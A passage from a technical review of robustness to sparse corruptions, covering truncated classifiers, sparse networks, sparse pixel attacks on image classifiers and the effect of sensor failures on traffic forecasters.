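When inputs are correlated, the two bounds no longer match. The lower bound requires a budget larger by a factor of 1/√ζ, where ζ is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. ζ equals 1 for independent inputs and approaches 0 when the inputs nearly determine one another. With ζ = 0.01, the required budget is ten times as large. The upper bound also gains a factor that depends on the correlations. Delgosha and colleagues left this gap open in 2021 and still stated optimality only for the diagonal case in their 2024 paper.

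Correlation between inputs can help the defender, because neighbouring inputs contain information about a value the attacker has erased. They can also reveal that a value is wrong, as with the stuck freeway sensor. Trimming uses only the size of each product, so a classifier that compares neighbours might do better. The case of correlated inputs is still open, and it matters most in practice because pixels and road sensors are usually strongly correlated.

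### Learning the weights from examples

FilTrun requires μ and Σ, and its search for the best set of inputs can take a lot of computation. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* proves that the filtering step is unnecessary in the diagonal model. A truncated classifier whose weights minimise its robust error is also asymptotically optimal, because the weights of vulnerable inputs can go to zero. With real data, adversarial training replaces this calculation.

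The 2024 paper proves that such training generalises to new data from any distribution. Suppose that training finds the weights with the lowest worst-case error on N examples. With high probability, their robust error on new data exceeds that of the best truncated linear classifier by at most

c √(n ln(eNM/n) / N),

plus a smaller term that also shrinks as N grows. Here c is an unspecified constant, and M is the number of ways to choose 2k of the n inputs plus the number of ways to choose 2.

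M comes from the main step of the proof. Comparing every pair of products determines their order, and therefore which ones truncation drops. Each comparison, and each possible sum of the remaining products, is a weighted sum, so Delgosha and colleagues can use known results about linear classifiers even though the attacker can change the input in infinitely many ways.

The guarantee needs a lot of data. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. With k = 10, the square root is 1.12, so the bound is uninformative unless c is well below 1. If c were 1, reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 8 million images. The theorem also covers only two classes and a single truncated unit, not a network.

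### Truncation in the first layer of a network

*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* also tested truncation in neural networks. For MNIST, the researchers used five fully connected layers and replaced the weighted sums in the first with truncated ones, using k = 10, which limits the fault before it reaches later layers. For CIFAR-10, they applied truncation before the first layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network, and describe this extension as heuristic.

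They trained the networks on images altered by Sparse-RS, an attack that searches at random for harmful pixel changes. During training, it could change ten pixels and query the network 300 times. The attack could also set pixel values far outside their normal range, so their size was effectively unlimited. The table gives accuracies in percent, with robust accuracy for three query limits.

| Network | Clean | Pixels changed | 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
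|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 98.0 | 3, 5 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7 | 3 | 95.5 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7 | 5 | 93.6 | 89.7 | 81.8 |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7 | 8 | 85.9 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 87.7 | 3 | 64.5 | 52.7 | 39.7 |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 87.3 | 3 | 77.7 | 71.7 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 87.7 | 8 | 52.9 | 40.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 87.3 | 8 | 70.7 | 61.3 | 53.1 |

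Adversarial training made the MNIST network more robust only when combined with truncation, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Robust accuracy was still falling at 5,000 queries, so a longer or better search would probably find more failures. The results cover only one attack, so they are not guarantees like the certified accuracies of defences that mask features before pooling.

Truncation helps less on MNIST when an attack can use only valid pixel values. A second attack searched for the smallest number of pixels that would change the network's answer. When pixels could reach 100 times their normal range, the median number needed was 1 for the plain MNIST network and 17 for the truncated one. Within the normal range, the medians were 13 and 21. On CIFAR-10, the advantage persisted within the normal range, with medians of 3 and 17. A sensor with a wide range of possible readings is closer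 to the expanded-range case than a pixel is.

For a fixed k, the extra operations that truncation adds to each unit are proportional to the number of inputs. The researchers say the network remained fast but give no timings. Analysis by Synthesis, an earlier defence for MNIST, repeats a 50-step optimisation 1,000 times for each prediction. Its robust accuracy against 12-pixel changes was 45% under the Sparse-RS attack, and it fell to 0 when pixels could take values outside their normal range.

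### Learned alternatives to the sum

Bozyigit (2026), in *Beyond Weighted Summation*, lets the network learn how to combine its products by blending the usual sum with two other rules. One makes each product positive and then weights it by its size raised to a learned power. The other gives more weight to products that resemble the rest. The abstract compares a robustness score of 0.991 with a baseline of 0.890, but the first figure comes from a fully connected network and the second from a convolutional one. The score rose from 0.984 to 0.991 in the fully connected network and from 0.890 to 0.898 in the convolutional one. The noise also changed every pixel slightly, so the test did not measure robustness to sparse corruption.

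The power rule would not protect against a single large fault. The networks learned values of p between 0.43 and 0.50, which Bozyigit interprets as suppressing extreme values. These values reduce the weight of large negative products almost to zero, but they increase the weight of large positive ones. If the first of the ten products above becomes +10, it gets about 25% of the weight at p = 0.45, compared with 10% in a plain average. The blended unit also retains part of the ordinary sum, so one unbounded input can dominate it. Bozyigit leaves a comparison with trimmed means to future work.

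### Sparse weights and sparse activations

In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) use a sparse hidden layer in which each unit reads a random subset of the layer's inputs, much like Harris's sparsely connected features. They also keep only the strongest outputs in each layer and set the rest to 0. This is almost the opposite of trimming, which discards the largest products.

Their argument is that sparse patterns rarely overlap by chance. Suppose a stored pattern has 24 active positions out of 1,000, and an input matches it if at least 12 of those 24 are active. The pattern is then still recognisable after losing half of its active positions. A random input with 24 active positions matches with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, while one with 500 matches 58% of the time. The advantage requires values of similar size, since one huge value alone can produce a match. In the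 researchers' simulations, false matches increased significantly as the inputs grew larger relative to the stored pattern.

For MNIST, they set between 0% and 50% of the pixels, chosen at random, to a value near white. They scored each network by its total correct answers across 11 noise levels, out of a possible 110,000. The table gives these scores as percentages for networks with two convolutional layers and one hidden layer.

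| Network | Clean accuracy | Score across noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Fully dense | 99.3 | 88.2 |
| Sparse activations throughout, sparse hidden weights | 99.1 | 94.3 |
| The same, with dense hidden weights | 98.2 | 91.2 |
| Sparse convolutional activations, dense hidden layer | 98.9 | 93.0 |
| The same, with sparse hidden weights | 98.9 | 64.2 |

The last row doesn't fit the researchers' conclusion that sparsity at any level helps. Sparse weights improved the score when the hidden layer's activations were also sparse, but lowered it sharply when the activations were dense. On recordings of spoken words mixed with white noise, the sparse network gave 29% more correct answers across the noise levels than the best dense one. But white noise alters the whole recording, so this is evidence about dense corruption. The sparse networks needed far fewer multiplications in principle but ran no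 faster, because the software could not take advantage of the zeros.

In *The Role Of Biology In Deep Learning*, Bain (2022) tested sparse weights on their own, using the same kind of pixel noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and networks that kept 3% or 30% of their weights. When results were averaged over eight training runs, no network was consistently the most robust, and Bain rejected the hypothesis that sparse weights alone improve robustness to noise. He suggests that sparse activations, alone or combined with sparse weights, may explain the 2019 gains. His CIFAR-10 networks were fully connected, so the test provides little evidence about modern image classifiers. *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (2022) reports better robustness to noise with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but that work also changed the training method and normalisation.

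Results on larger datasets are more favourable to sparse weights if the connections are selected during training. In *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) repeatedly removed weak connections and added new ones as the network trained. They tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. At the most severe noise level, the version with 10% of its weights removed had nearly 25% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than the dense version. Removing so few connections barely limits where a fault can spread, and Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gain to a training effect that makes the network rely less on fine detail.

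## Architectures compared under worst-case changes to a few pixels

Impulse noise falls on random pixels, while an attacker can choose the most harmful ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces a new attack of this kind. When it can change any 50 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet photograph, about 0.1%, a standard ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of 3.3%. Three adversarially trained ResNets reach 4.0% to 7.7%, and XCiT, an adversarially trained transformer, reaches 26.4%. The networks also differ in training, which on the smaller CIFAR-10 images matters far more than the choice between a transformer and a ResNet.

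### Why weak attacks make a network look strong

A classifier's margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. An attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. Most attacks use the margin's gradient to predict which changes will lower the margin. If g is the gradient at one pixel and v is the change to its three colour values, the predicted change in the margin is g · v. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that this prediction can be wrong by up to λ|v|²/2, where λ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel changes.

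For a full change to a colour pixel, |v|² can be as large as 3, so the error can reach 1.5λ. If each colour value can move by only 8/255, the largest predicted effect is about 32 times smaller, but the largest possible error is about 1,000 times smaller. The gradient is therefore a much better guide to the effects of small changes than of large ones.

Partway through attacks on five ImageNet networks, the correlation between the margin changes predicted from the gradient and the actual changes ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. For the 0.1% of pixels that seemed most promising in an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the predicted effect of changing one pixel was to lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but the change raised it by 0.020.

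A random search avoids this problem but wastes many attempts. Sparse-RS, the attack used in the earlier tests of truncated networks, picks pixels and values at random and keeps a change only if it helps the attack. The standard test, sparse-AutoAttack, combines Sparse-RS with two versions of a gradient attack. Each of the three can run for 10,000 steps, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail (*Sparse-PGD*, 2024).

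The new attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), combines both ideas. At each step, it swaps some of the changed pixels for others, using the gradient to guide the choice. It sets each new colour value to 0 or 1 according to the sign of the gradient. It then runs the network and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. Removing this check raised the share of images that survived the attack by 9 to 29 percentage points.

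The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, on 1,000 ImageNet images with 50 changed pixels. PGD0 is an older attack that takes gradient steps and then limits the changes to the allowed number of pixels.

| Network | PGD0 | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 48.2 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 26.7 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
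| ResNet-50, multi-step adversarial training | 36.6 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-50, one-step adversarial training | 29.7 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| XCiT-S12, adversarial training | 55.1 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

Under PGD0, the standard ResNet-50 looks much more robust than the three adversarially trained ResNets, but under the stronger attacks it is the least robust of all. Sparse-RS ranks the networks in the same order as GRS but overstates XCiT's lead over the best ResNet, which is 31 points under Sparse-RS and 19 under GRS.

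Even a strong attack can miss a harmful change, so these figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, whereas the certificates for patch defences give lower bounds. If an image counts as robust only when it survives both sparse-AutoAttack and GRS, robust accuracy falls to 23.4% for XCiT and 6.1% for the two adversarially trained ResNet-50s.

### One transformer and four ResNets on ImageNet

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an image that a network already misclassifies does not count as robust. The next table therefore adds clean accuracy. For the adversarially trained networks, this comes from RobustBench, the public collection from which the networks were taken. The last column only estimates the fooling rate at 50 pixels, because the clean accuracies come from larger sets of images than the robust accuracies. All figures are percentages, and the robust accuracies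 are for GRS.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | Fooling rate, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 17.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 96 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 52.9 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, multi-step adversarial | 64.0 | 20.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 | 88 |
| ResNet-50, one-step adversarial | 55.6 | 16.9 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 88 |
| XCiT-S12, adversarial | 72.3 | 44.6 | 26.4 | 14.5 | 64 |

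XCiT's higher clean accuracy explains only a small part of its lead over the adversarially trained ResNets. When 50 pixels are changed, more than a third of XCiT's correct predictions stay correct, compared with an eighth for the best ResNets. Model size does not explain the lead, since XCiT-S12 and ResNet-50 both have about 26 million parameters.

Differences in training could explain some of it. All four adversarially trained networks learned from images with small changes to every pixel, under an l-infinity limit. But XCiT was trained with a recipe designed for robust transformers, while one of the ResNet-50s was trained with a low-compute method that uses a single attack step. L-infinity training gave the ResNets little protection against changes to scattered pixels. With 20 pixels changed, the standard ResNet-50 did better than two of the three adversarially trained ResNets, partly because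 its clean accuracy was higher.

XCiT is also an unusual transformer. Its main attention step works across channels instead of tokens. It measures how similarly each pair of channels varies over all the tokens and uses these similarities as weights to mix the channels within each token. Small convolutions then pass information between neighbouring tokens. Only the last layers use ordinary attention, which lets the class token collect information from the image.

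A corrupted token in XCiT can still alter the channel weights for the whole image. But in most of the network, the other tokens do not average in its content directly, so it cannot dominate their outputs as a single token can in ViT or DeiT. XCiT's result is therefore weak evidence of how ViT or DeiT would perform against changes to scattered pixels.

### Training matters more on CIFAR-10

The same researchers tested more networks on CIFAR-10, with 20 changed pixels per image. The table groups the networks by the type of change they were trained to resist. The label ResNet-18 also covers a close variant, PreAct ResNet-18. WideResNet-28 is larger, with more channels per layer. Most of the clean accuracies again come from RobustBench. For the two networks trained against sparse changes, the table instead gives accuracy under the weakest attack. This is a lower bound on clean accuracy, because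 any image classified correctly after an attack must have been classified correctly before it.

| Network | Trained against | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | l-infinity changes | 90.1 | 8.5 |
| ResNet-18, two versions | l-infinity changes | 84.6 and 87.4 | 5.0 and 4.6 |
| WideResNet-28, two versions | l-infinity changes | 92.2 and 92.4 | 3.4 and 3.1 |
| ResNet-18, two versions | l2 changes | 89.8 and 90.6 | 6.4 and 7.9 |
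| WideResNet-28, two versions | l2 changes | 91.8 and 95.2 | 11.8 and 7.5 |
| ResNet-18 | sparse changes | at least 80.4 | 34.8 |
| ResNet-18 | sparse changes, TRADES loss | at least 85.8 | 58.0 |

Among the networks trained against l-infinity changes, XCiT still leads, but only by 3.5 to 5.4 points. Its fooling rate is about 91%, compared with 94% to 97% for the ResNets. The test may be too hard to show a larger difference, since accuracy under attack is close to zero for all five networks. Twenty pixels make up 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, about 20 times the share that 50 pixels make up in an ImageNet image.

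Robustness to l-infinity changes is a poor predictor of robustness to changes in scattered pixels. On RobustBench's l-infinity test, the two WideResNets reach about 67%, while XCiT and the two smaller ResNets reach 56% to 59%. Against changes to 20 scattered pixels, the WideResNets are the least robust. Training against l2 changes gives better protection against scattered pixels, and one WideResNet trained this way does better than XCiT. This makes sense because an l2 limit allows an attacker to concentrate the change on fewer pixels.

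Sparse training has by far the largest effect. The best result, 58.0%, comes from a small ResNet trained on sparse changes with TRADES, a loss that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on the clean and altered versions of an image. The same architecture trained against l-infinity changes reaches 4.6%. In a related test with 10 changed pixels, robust accuracy was 0.1% after standard training, 22.5% after l-infinity training and 57.3% after sparse training without TRADES. With 30 changed pixels, it fell to 0.4% after l-infinity training and 19.7% after sparse training without TRADES.

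The 58.0% figure may still be too high. The network was trained against the gradient attack in sparse-AutoAttack, and both versions of that attack leave more than 80% of the images correctly classified. Sparse-RS lowers that share to 61.4%, which suggests that much of the apparent resistance to the gradient attack comes from misleading gradients. An earlier version of GRS lowered it to 55.3% after more than twice as many steps.

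### Why sparse training is difficult

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the current network and adjusts its weights to resist the attack. When the attack can alter only a few pixels, a small weight adjustment can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful to alter. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) derives a bound on how far the training gradient can jump when this happens, which grows with the distance between the old and new corruptions.

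A common training budget for CIFAR-10 allows changes to 360 colour values, or 120 pixels. Two such corruptions that change different pixels can be 26.8 apart in Euclidean distance, while two corruptions under an l-infinity limit of 8/255 can be at most 3.5 apart.

Training therefore needs a strong attack, which makes it slow. With 20 attack steps per update, a ResNet-18 reached a robust accuracy of 36.2% with plain sparse training and 61.7% with TRADES, under sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels. With one attack step, the figures fell to 0.0% and 31.0%.

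The failure at one step also shows how a weak attack can give a false impression of robustness. One network that Zhong and colleagues trained this way correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, but none under sparse-AutoAttack. The stronger attack chose very different pixels, and the researchers attribute the failure mainly to the choice of pixels rather than the size of the changes. Their remedy uses softer training labels and a loss similar to TRADES, which both make the training gradient change more smoothly.

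### Comparisons with the same training

Zhong and colleagues also applied the same sparse training on CIFAR-10 to a PreAct ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T (a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers) and Swin-T (the transformer with local attention). Under sparse-AutoAttack with 20 changed pixels, robust accuracy was 78.6% for ConvNeXt-T, 63.0% for the ResNet and 58.9% for Swin-T.

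ConvNeXt-T beats Swin-T by 20 points, and because the two networks are about the same size, this gap is better evidence about architecture than XCiT's lead on ImageNet. But the researchers link Swin's weak result to the small dataset and the lack of pretraining, since transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks, so the ranking could change on ImageNet. The gap between the two convolutional networks is almost as large, so much of the effect of architecture can't be explained by the difference between convolution and attention.

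Other comparisons mostly use dense changes, and they disagree. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* describes a test in which ResNet-50, a convolutional network, matched or beat DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size and training. It adds that transformers are more fragile during adversarial training and often need a carefully chosen procedure to avoid collapse. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites the 2021 comparison by Bai and colleagues, a study that found no consistent advantage for transformers after standard training, and another in which a special training method made transformers more robust than convolutional networks. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with its own benchmark, reports an advantage for adversarially trained transformers. Using the same training recipe for both architectures may not resolve the disagreement, because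 a recipe can suit one better than the other.

Shirian and colleagues tested standard networks on ImageNet with an l1 limit of 20, which allows large changes to a few values. Their three attacks fooled ViT-B/16 on 64% to 76% of images and ResNet-50 on 86% to 90%. The attacks kept at least 95% of their success when the researchers also capped the change to each value at 4/255 to 16/255, depending on the attack and network, so they did not depend on large changes. With a cap of 4/255, an attacker must change at least 1,275 values to reach the l1 limit. The transformer's advantage in this test therefore extends to fairly dense changes and is weak evidence about changes to a few scattered pixels.

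### Fully connected networks and mixers

Evidence on fully connected networks is older and less direct. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a small fixed pattern to a few training images of one class. After training, they added the pattern to test images and measured how often it raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1.

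On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, fully connected networks learned to associate a small pattern with a class from fewer than 100 altered images out of 60,000. A small convolutional network needed slightly more. ResNets and VGG-16 hardly learned the pattern, but the researchers trained them on CIFAR-10, so the difference may come from the data.

Maps of the fully connected network's weights suggest that it learned the pattern through the weights for pixels in the top left corner. These pixels normally carry no information in MNIST images, and their weights were small but grew as more training images contained the pattern. A fully connected layer has separate weights for every pixel, so it can learn to respond to a few pixels in one corner. A convolution uses the same weights across the whole image, so learning the pattern also changes how it processes the other pixels.

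In a separate test, Yang and colleagues trained networks on clean images and then set random nonzero pixels to zero. With half of these pixels gone, the fully connected networks still gave the correct class an average probability of about 0.9. The convolutional networks gave it a lower probability. The fully connected networks were the least sensitive to missing pixels and the quickest to learn the small pattern, which runs against the researchers' suggestion that architectures sensitive to a few pixels learn such patterns more easily.

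A network's tolerance of random pixel losses is also weak evidence that it can withstand changes to pixels an attacker chooses. In the tests of truncation, an ordinary fully connected MNIST network had zero robust accuracy when an attacker could change three pixels, though the attacker could set them to values far outside the normal range.

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, tested the all-MLP mixer, but only against dense changes. They conclude that its robustness generally lies between that of transformers and convolutional networks. However, among three networks with almost the same clean accuracy on ImageNet (76% to 77%), the mixer was the most robust when every colour value could change by up to 0.3/255. Its robust accuracy was 36.6%, compared with 31.7% for ViT-B/16 and 13.7% for ResNet-50. The researchers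 used publicly available networks that had been trained differently, so they caution that other factors may have affected the results.

The mixer did much worse against universal perturbations, single patterns designed to fool a network on most images. With a limit of 10/255, patterns designed for other networks fooled the mixers on more than 95% of images, ViT-B/16 on 12% to 42%, and ResNet-50 on 26% to 63%. Yet the mixer handled ordinary noise and blur better than ResNet-50, with 47.0% accuracy compared with 39.2%. Benz and colleagues do not have a clear explanation for its weakness to universal perturbations. The mixer's fixed token-mixing weights might contribute, since they process the same pattern in the same way in every image, but a ResNet's weights are fixed too.

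They also trained small networks to distinguish just two images, one with a vertical stripe and one with a horizontal stripe. Fooling the convolutional network took a change with an l2 norm of 12.6, compared with 25.1 for the fully connected network and 27.8 for the transformer. The attack added stripes across the whole image against the convolutional network, but mainly one stripe in the centre against the fully connected network. Shared weights let a convolution recognise the same feature anywhere, so an attacker can also place evidence for the wrong class anywhere. Two training images are too few to rank the architectures, but the patterns illustrate how reusing weights can help an attacker who is free to choose where to make changes.

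### Why scattered pixels and patches can favour different architectures

In matched tests, one adversarial patch fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet50. Against scattered pixel changes, however, XCiT does better than ResNets. These results differ partly because DeiT and XCiT are different transformers. The two attacks also differ enough that the same two networks could rank differently under each.

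A 16-by-16 patch contains 256 pixels, about five times the 50 that a scattered attack may change. But a patch attacker must keep all the changes together, while a scattered attacker can choose the most sensitive pixels anywhere in the image. Neither threat includes the other, so robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to the other.

In a transformer that splits the image into 16 by 16 pixel squares, an adversarial patch aligned with one square lets the attacker set all 768 input values of one token. This makes it easier to change the token enough to attract most of the attention. Fifty pixels placed at random fall in about 44 different tokens, and each pixel sets only 3 of its token's values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, one pixel can move a token's input by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.7, compared with 27.7 for the whole square. An attacker could put all 50 pixels in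 the same token, but would still control only about a fifth of its values.

Each unit in the first layer of a ResNet-50 reads a window of 7 by 7 pixels, so one pixel supplies 3 of its 147 inputs, or 2%, compared with 0.4% for a transformer's token. With random weights scaled by fan-in, a scattered pixel therefore stands out more in the ResNet's first features than in a transformer's tokens. Scattered pixels also reach more of the ResNet's first features than clustered pixels do. These differences may explain why transformers became more robust than ResNets when Fu and colleagues scattered the changed pixels over many patches.

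The difference in the first layer cannot explain XCiT's lead, because XCiT creates its tokens with a series of small convolutions. Its advantage may come from mixing channels instead of tokens, from its training, or from both. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not include patch attacks or a plain transformer such as DeiT, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

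## What a failed sensor does to forecasts for healthy sensors

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer for the whole image, a forecaster for a sensor network gives a separate forecast for each sensor, so researchers can measure how much a failed sensor harms the forecasts for working ones. A channel-independent forecaster protects those forecasts completely, because no sensor's data can influence another sensor's forecast. A channel-dependent forecaster can be far more accurate while every sensor works, but it can lose this advantage when many fail. On one Californian highway network, Shabanpour and colleagues found that a channel-dependent model's error was 42.9% lower than a channel-independent model's when all the detectors worked, but 7.4% higher when half of them had failed.

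### How a default value reaches every forecast

The channel-dependent model in that study, SOFTS, uses the pooling design from the freeway example. It turns each sensor's last 96 readings into a vector of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and gives every sensor the same pooled summary of all the embeddings.

When a sensor stops transmitting, the monitoring system fills the gap with a default value, typically the sensor's average over the training data. SOFTS embeds this value as if it were a real reading, and pooling then spreads the error to the forecasts for every sensor.

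For example, suppose each embedding is a single number that measures how heavy the traffic is, and the pooling step takes a plain average. At rush hour, four detectors have embeddings of 8, 9, 7 and 8, so the shared value is 8. If the fourth detector fails and its default produces an embedding of 3, the shared value falls to 6.75. The model then forecasts traffic at the other three detectors using a shared value that indicates lighter traffic across the network, even though their own readings are correct.

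With 358 detectors, a plain average reduces the error from one failed detector to 1/358 of its size. But if half the detectors fail, the average shifts by half of their mean error. At rush hour these errors don't cancel, because almost every default reading is too low.

### When half of a highway network fails

Shabanpour and colleagues tested this on three highway networks, PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08, which have 358, 307 and 170 detectors. Each detector counts passing vehicles every five minutes, and the models predicted the next four hours from the previous eight. In each network, they randomly chose half of the detectors to keep working throughout and scored only the forecasts for those, so all the failures were in the other half.

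The researchers compared SOFTS with PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts each sensor only from its own history. PatchTST's error on the healthy sensors cannot change when other sensors fail, so it provides a fixed reference. The table shows the percentage by which each model's mean squared error was below PatchTST's. The last column is for SOFTS with Latent Channel Completion (LCC), the researchers' method for replacing the embeddings of dead sensors.

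| Network | Detectors dead | SOFTS | SOFTS with LCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | none | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| PEMS03 | 40% | 8.6 | 42.9 |
| PEMS03 | 50% | −7.4 | 42.0 |
| PEMS04 | none | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| PEMS04 | 40% | 45.6 | 63.9 |
| PEMS04 | 50% | 35.8 | 63.6 |
| PEMS08 | none | 39.2 | 40.2 |
| PEMS08 | 40% | 30.2 | 42.9 |
| PEMS08 | 50% | 29.1 | 49.0 |

SOFTS fell behind PatchTST only on PEMS03, but the failures also made its forecasts much worse on PEMS04. With half the detectors failed, its error on the healthy ones rose by about 88% on PEMS03, 73% on PEMS04 and 17% on PEMS08.

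These outages are much larger than the sparse faults discussed so far. The smallest tested affected 20% of a network, so the results do not show how much harm a single dead detector does. The researchers also chose the failed detectors at random. A real power cut can disable a group of neighbouring detectors, which leaves less nearby information for a repair method to use.

### Filling in the missing embeddings

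LCC acts just before the pooling step, so the fault cannot spread. During training, it hides each sensor's embedding with 30% probability and learns to predict the hidden ones from the visible ones. The forecaster trains on both the original embeddings and the partly predicted ones, so it stays accurate when nothing is missing. In use, the monitoring system supplies a list of dead sensors, and LCC replaces only their embeddings. Altinses and Schwung also correct faults in latent features, in systems that combine images with sensor readings.

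With LCC, losing half the detectors reduced the advantage over PatchTST by at most one percentage point, and on PEMS08 the advantage grew by 8.8 points. Missing data cannot help a forecaster that already makes the best use of its inputs, so this model probably made poor use of the complete PEMS08 data. Each result is an average over only two training runs.

A simpler repair is to estimate the missing readings. Shabanpour and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, to predict each dead detector's readings from the other detectors, then gave the estimates to an ordinary SOFTS model. With half the detectors dead, this reduced the error by 38.5% on PEMS03 and 20.3% on PEMS04 compared with using default values. LCC reduced the remaining error by a further 13.9% and 28.6%. It was already about 3% ahead when no detectors had failed, so a small part of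 its lead has another cause.

The researchers argue that LCC does better because predicting an embedding is a lower-dimensional problem than reconstructing a sensor's readings. But in these experiments, an embedding has 512 numbers and a sensor's history has only 96. The comparison also changes more than where the repair happens, because LCC uses a neural network instead of a linear method and its forecaster was trained with some sensors hidden.

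To separate the effect of this training from that of the repair, the researchers kept the trained LCC model but withheld the list of dead sensors, so it used default values again. With half the sensors dead, its error rose by 33.4% on PEMS03, 37.6% on PEMS04 and 31.1% on PEMS08. They conclude that the repair accounts for the benefit. By these figures, though, the model would still beat PatchTST by about 23% on PEMS03 without the repair, while ordinary SOFTS does 7.4% worse than PatchTST. Training therefore explains roughly 30 of the 49 points that LCC regained on PEMS03, about half of the gain on PEMS04 and a fifth on PEMS08.

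LCC is less useful for short outages because it ignores whatever a sensor reported before it failed. When the whole eight-hour history was missing on PEMS03, LCC's error was 47.0% lower than that of a method that repeats the last reading, but it was only 9.4% lower when a quarter of the history was missing.

### Choosing whether to combine sensors

Combining sensors sometimes improves accuracy only slightly. On electricity consumption data from 321 customers, SOFTS had only 4.4% less error than PatchTST when every sensor worked. On a 358-sensor sample of the Bay Area freeway data, the difference was 0.7%. Shabanpour and colleagues suggest comparing the two types of model on complete data before deployment and choosing the channel-independent one if the difference is small. They reason that if other sensors barely improve a model's accuracy, their failure should barely reduce it.

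The freeway result only partly supports this reasoning. Withholding the list of dead sensors raised the LCC model's error on the freeway data by 7.1%, about ten times the improvement SOFTS had gained by combining sensors. It had no measurable effect on the electricity data. A small accuracy gain from combining sensors therefore does not guarantee that failures will do little harm, which is another reason to prefer the simpler model when the gain is small.

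LCC also depends on the list being correct. A stuck sensor would not appear on a list based on lost transmissions, so its misleading embedding would enter the shared vector unchanged. If the list wrongly included a healthy sensor, LCC would replace a good embedding with an estimate. An operator who wants to use LCC against silent faults therefore needs a separate way to find out which sensor failed.

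### SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues include silent faults in SensorFault-Bench, their benchmark of seven forecasters. Its four datasets cover air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and the full set of 862 freeway sensors, called Traffic. The eight types of fault are:

- constant offsets, weakened signals, random noise and single-reading spikes
- stretched and compressed timing
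- stuck sensors and gaps in the data from all sensors at once

A gap can cover up to about half of the input history. The other faults affect anywhere from one sensor to half of the sensors, depending on severity. The system fills gaps with the last valid reading, and the forecaster gets no warning that anything is wrong.

The benchmark reports three numbers for each model. Clean error is the mean squared error without faults, fault-time error is the error under the most harmful type of fault, and degradation is fault-time error divided by clean error. The table gives the results for Traffic.

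| Model | Clean error | Degradation | Fault-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 1.676 | 0.759 |
| ModernTCN, a convolutional network | 0.575 | 1.265 | 0.728 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained general forecaster | 0.602 | 1.911 | 1.150 |
| TSMixer, an all-MLP mixer | 0.631 | 1.290 | 0.814 |
| DLinear, a linear model | 0.684 | 1.177 | 0.806 |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 0.726 | 1.284 | 0.932 |
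| Repeating the previous day | 1.270 | 1.210 | 1.537 |

Degradation alone can mislead. Repeating the previous day's values (last row) has the second-lowest degradation, but only because its forecasts are poor to begin with. Its error during the fault is twice that of PatchTST.

PatchTST has the lowest error on clean data and the second-highest degradation, but its error during faults is still close to the best. When Windmann and colleagues made mild faults more common in the test, PatchTST's error during faults fell to 0.624, below ModernTCN's 0.666. The choice between the two models therefore depends on how severe an operator expects faults to be.

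The model with the lowest error during a fault varied by dataset. It was the recurrent network on the air quality and wind turbine data, DLinear on the transformer data and ModernTCN on Traffic. The same models did best when the researchers repeated the training twice with different random seeds.

### Where keeping sensors separate does not help

Failures did not affect PatchTST at all in the highway tests, where Shabanpour and colleagues scored only healthy sensors. Its high degradation on the Traffic test is consistent with that result, because the Traffic test scores all 862 sensors, including the faulty ones. A channel-independent model's forecast for a stuck sensor gets worse because its only input is that sensor's frozen readings. For example, if all sensors start with the same error, half of them fail, and the error on that half triples, the average error doubles.

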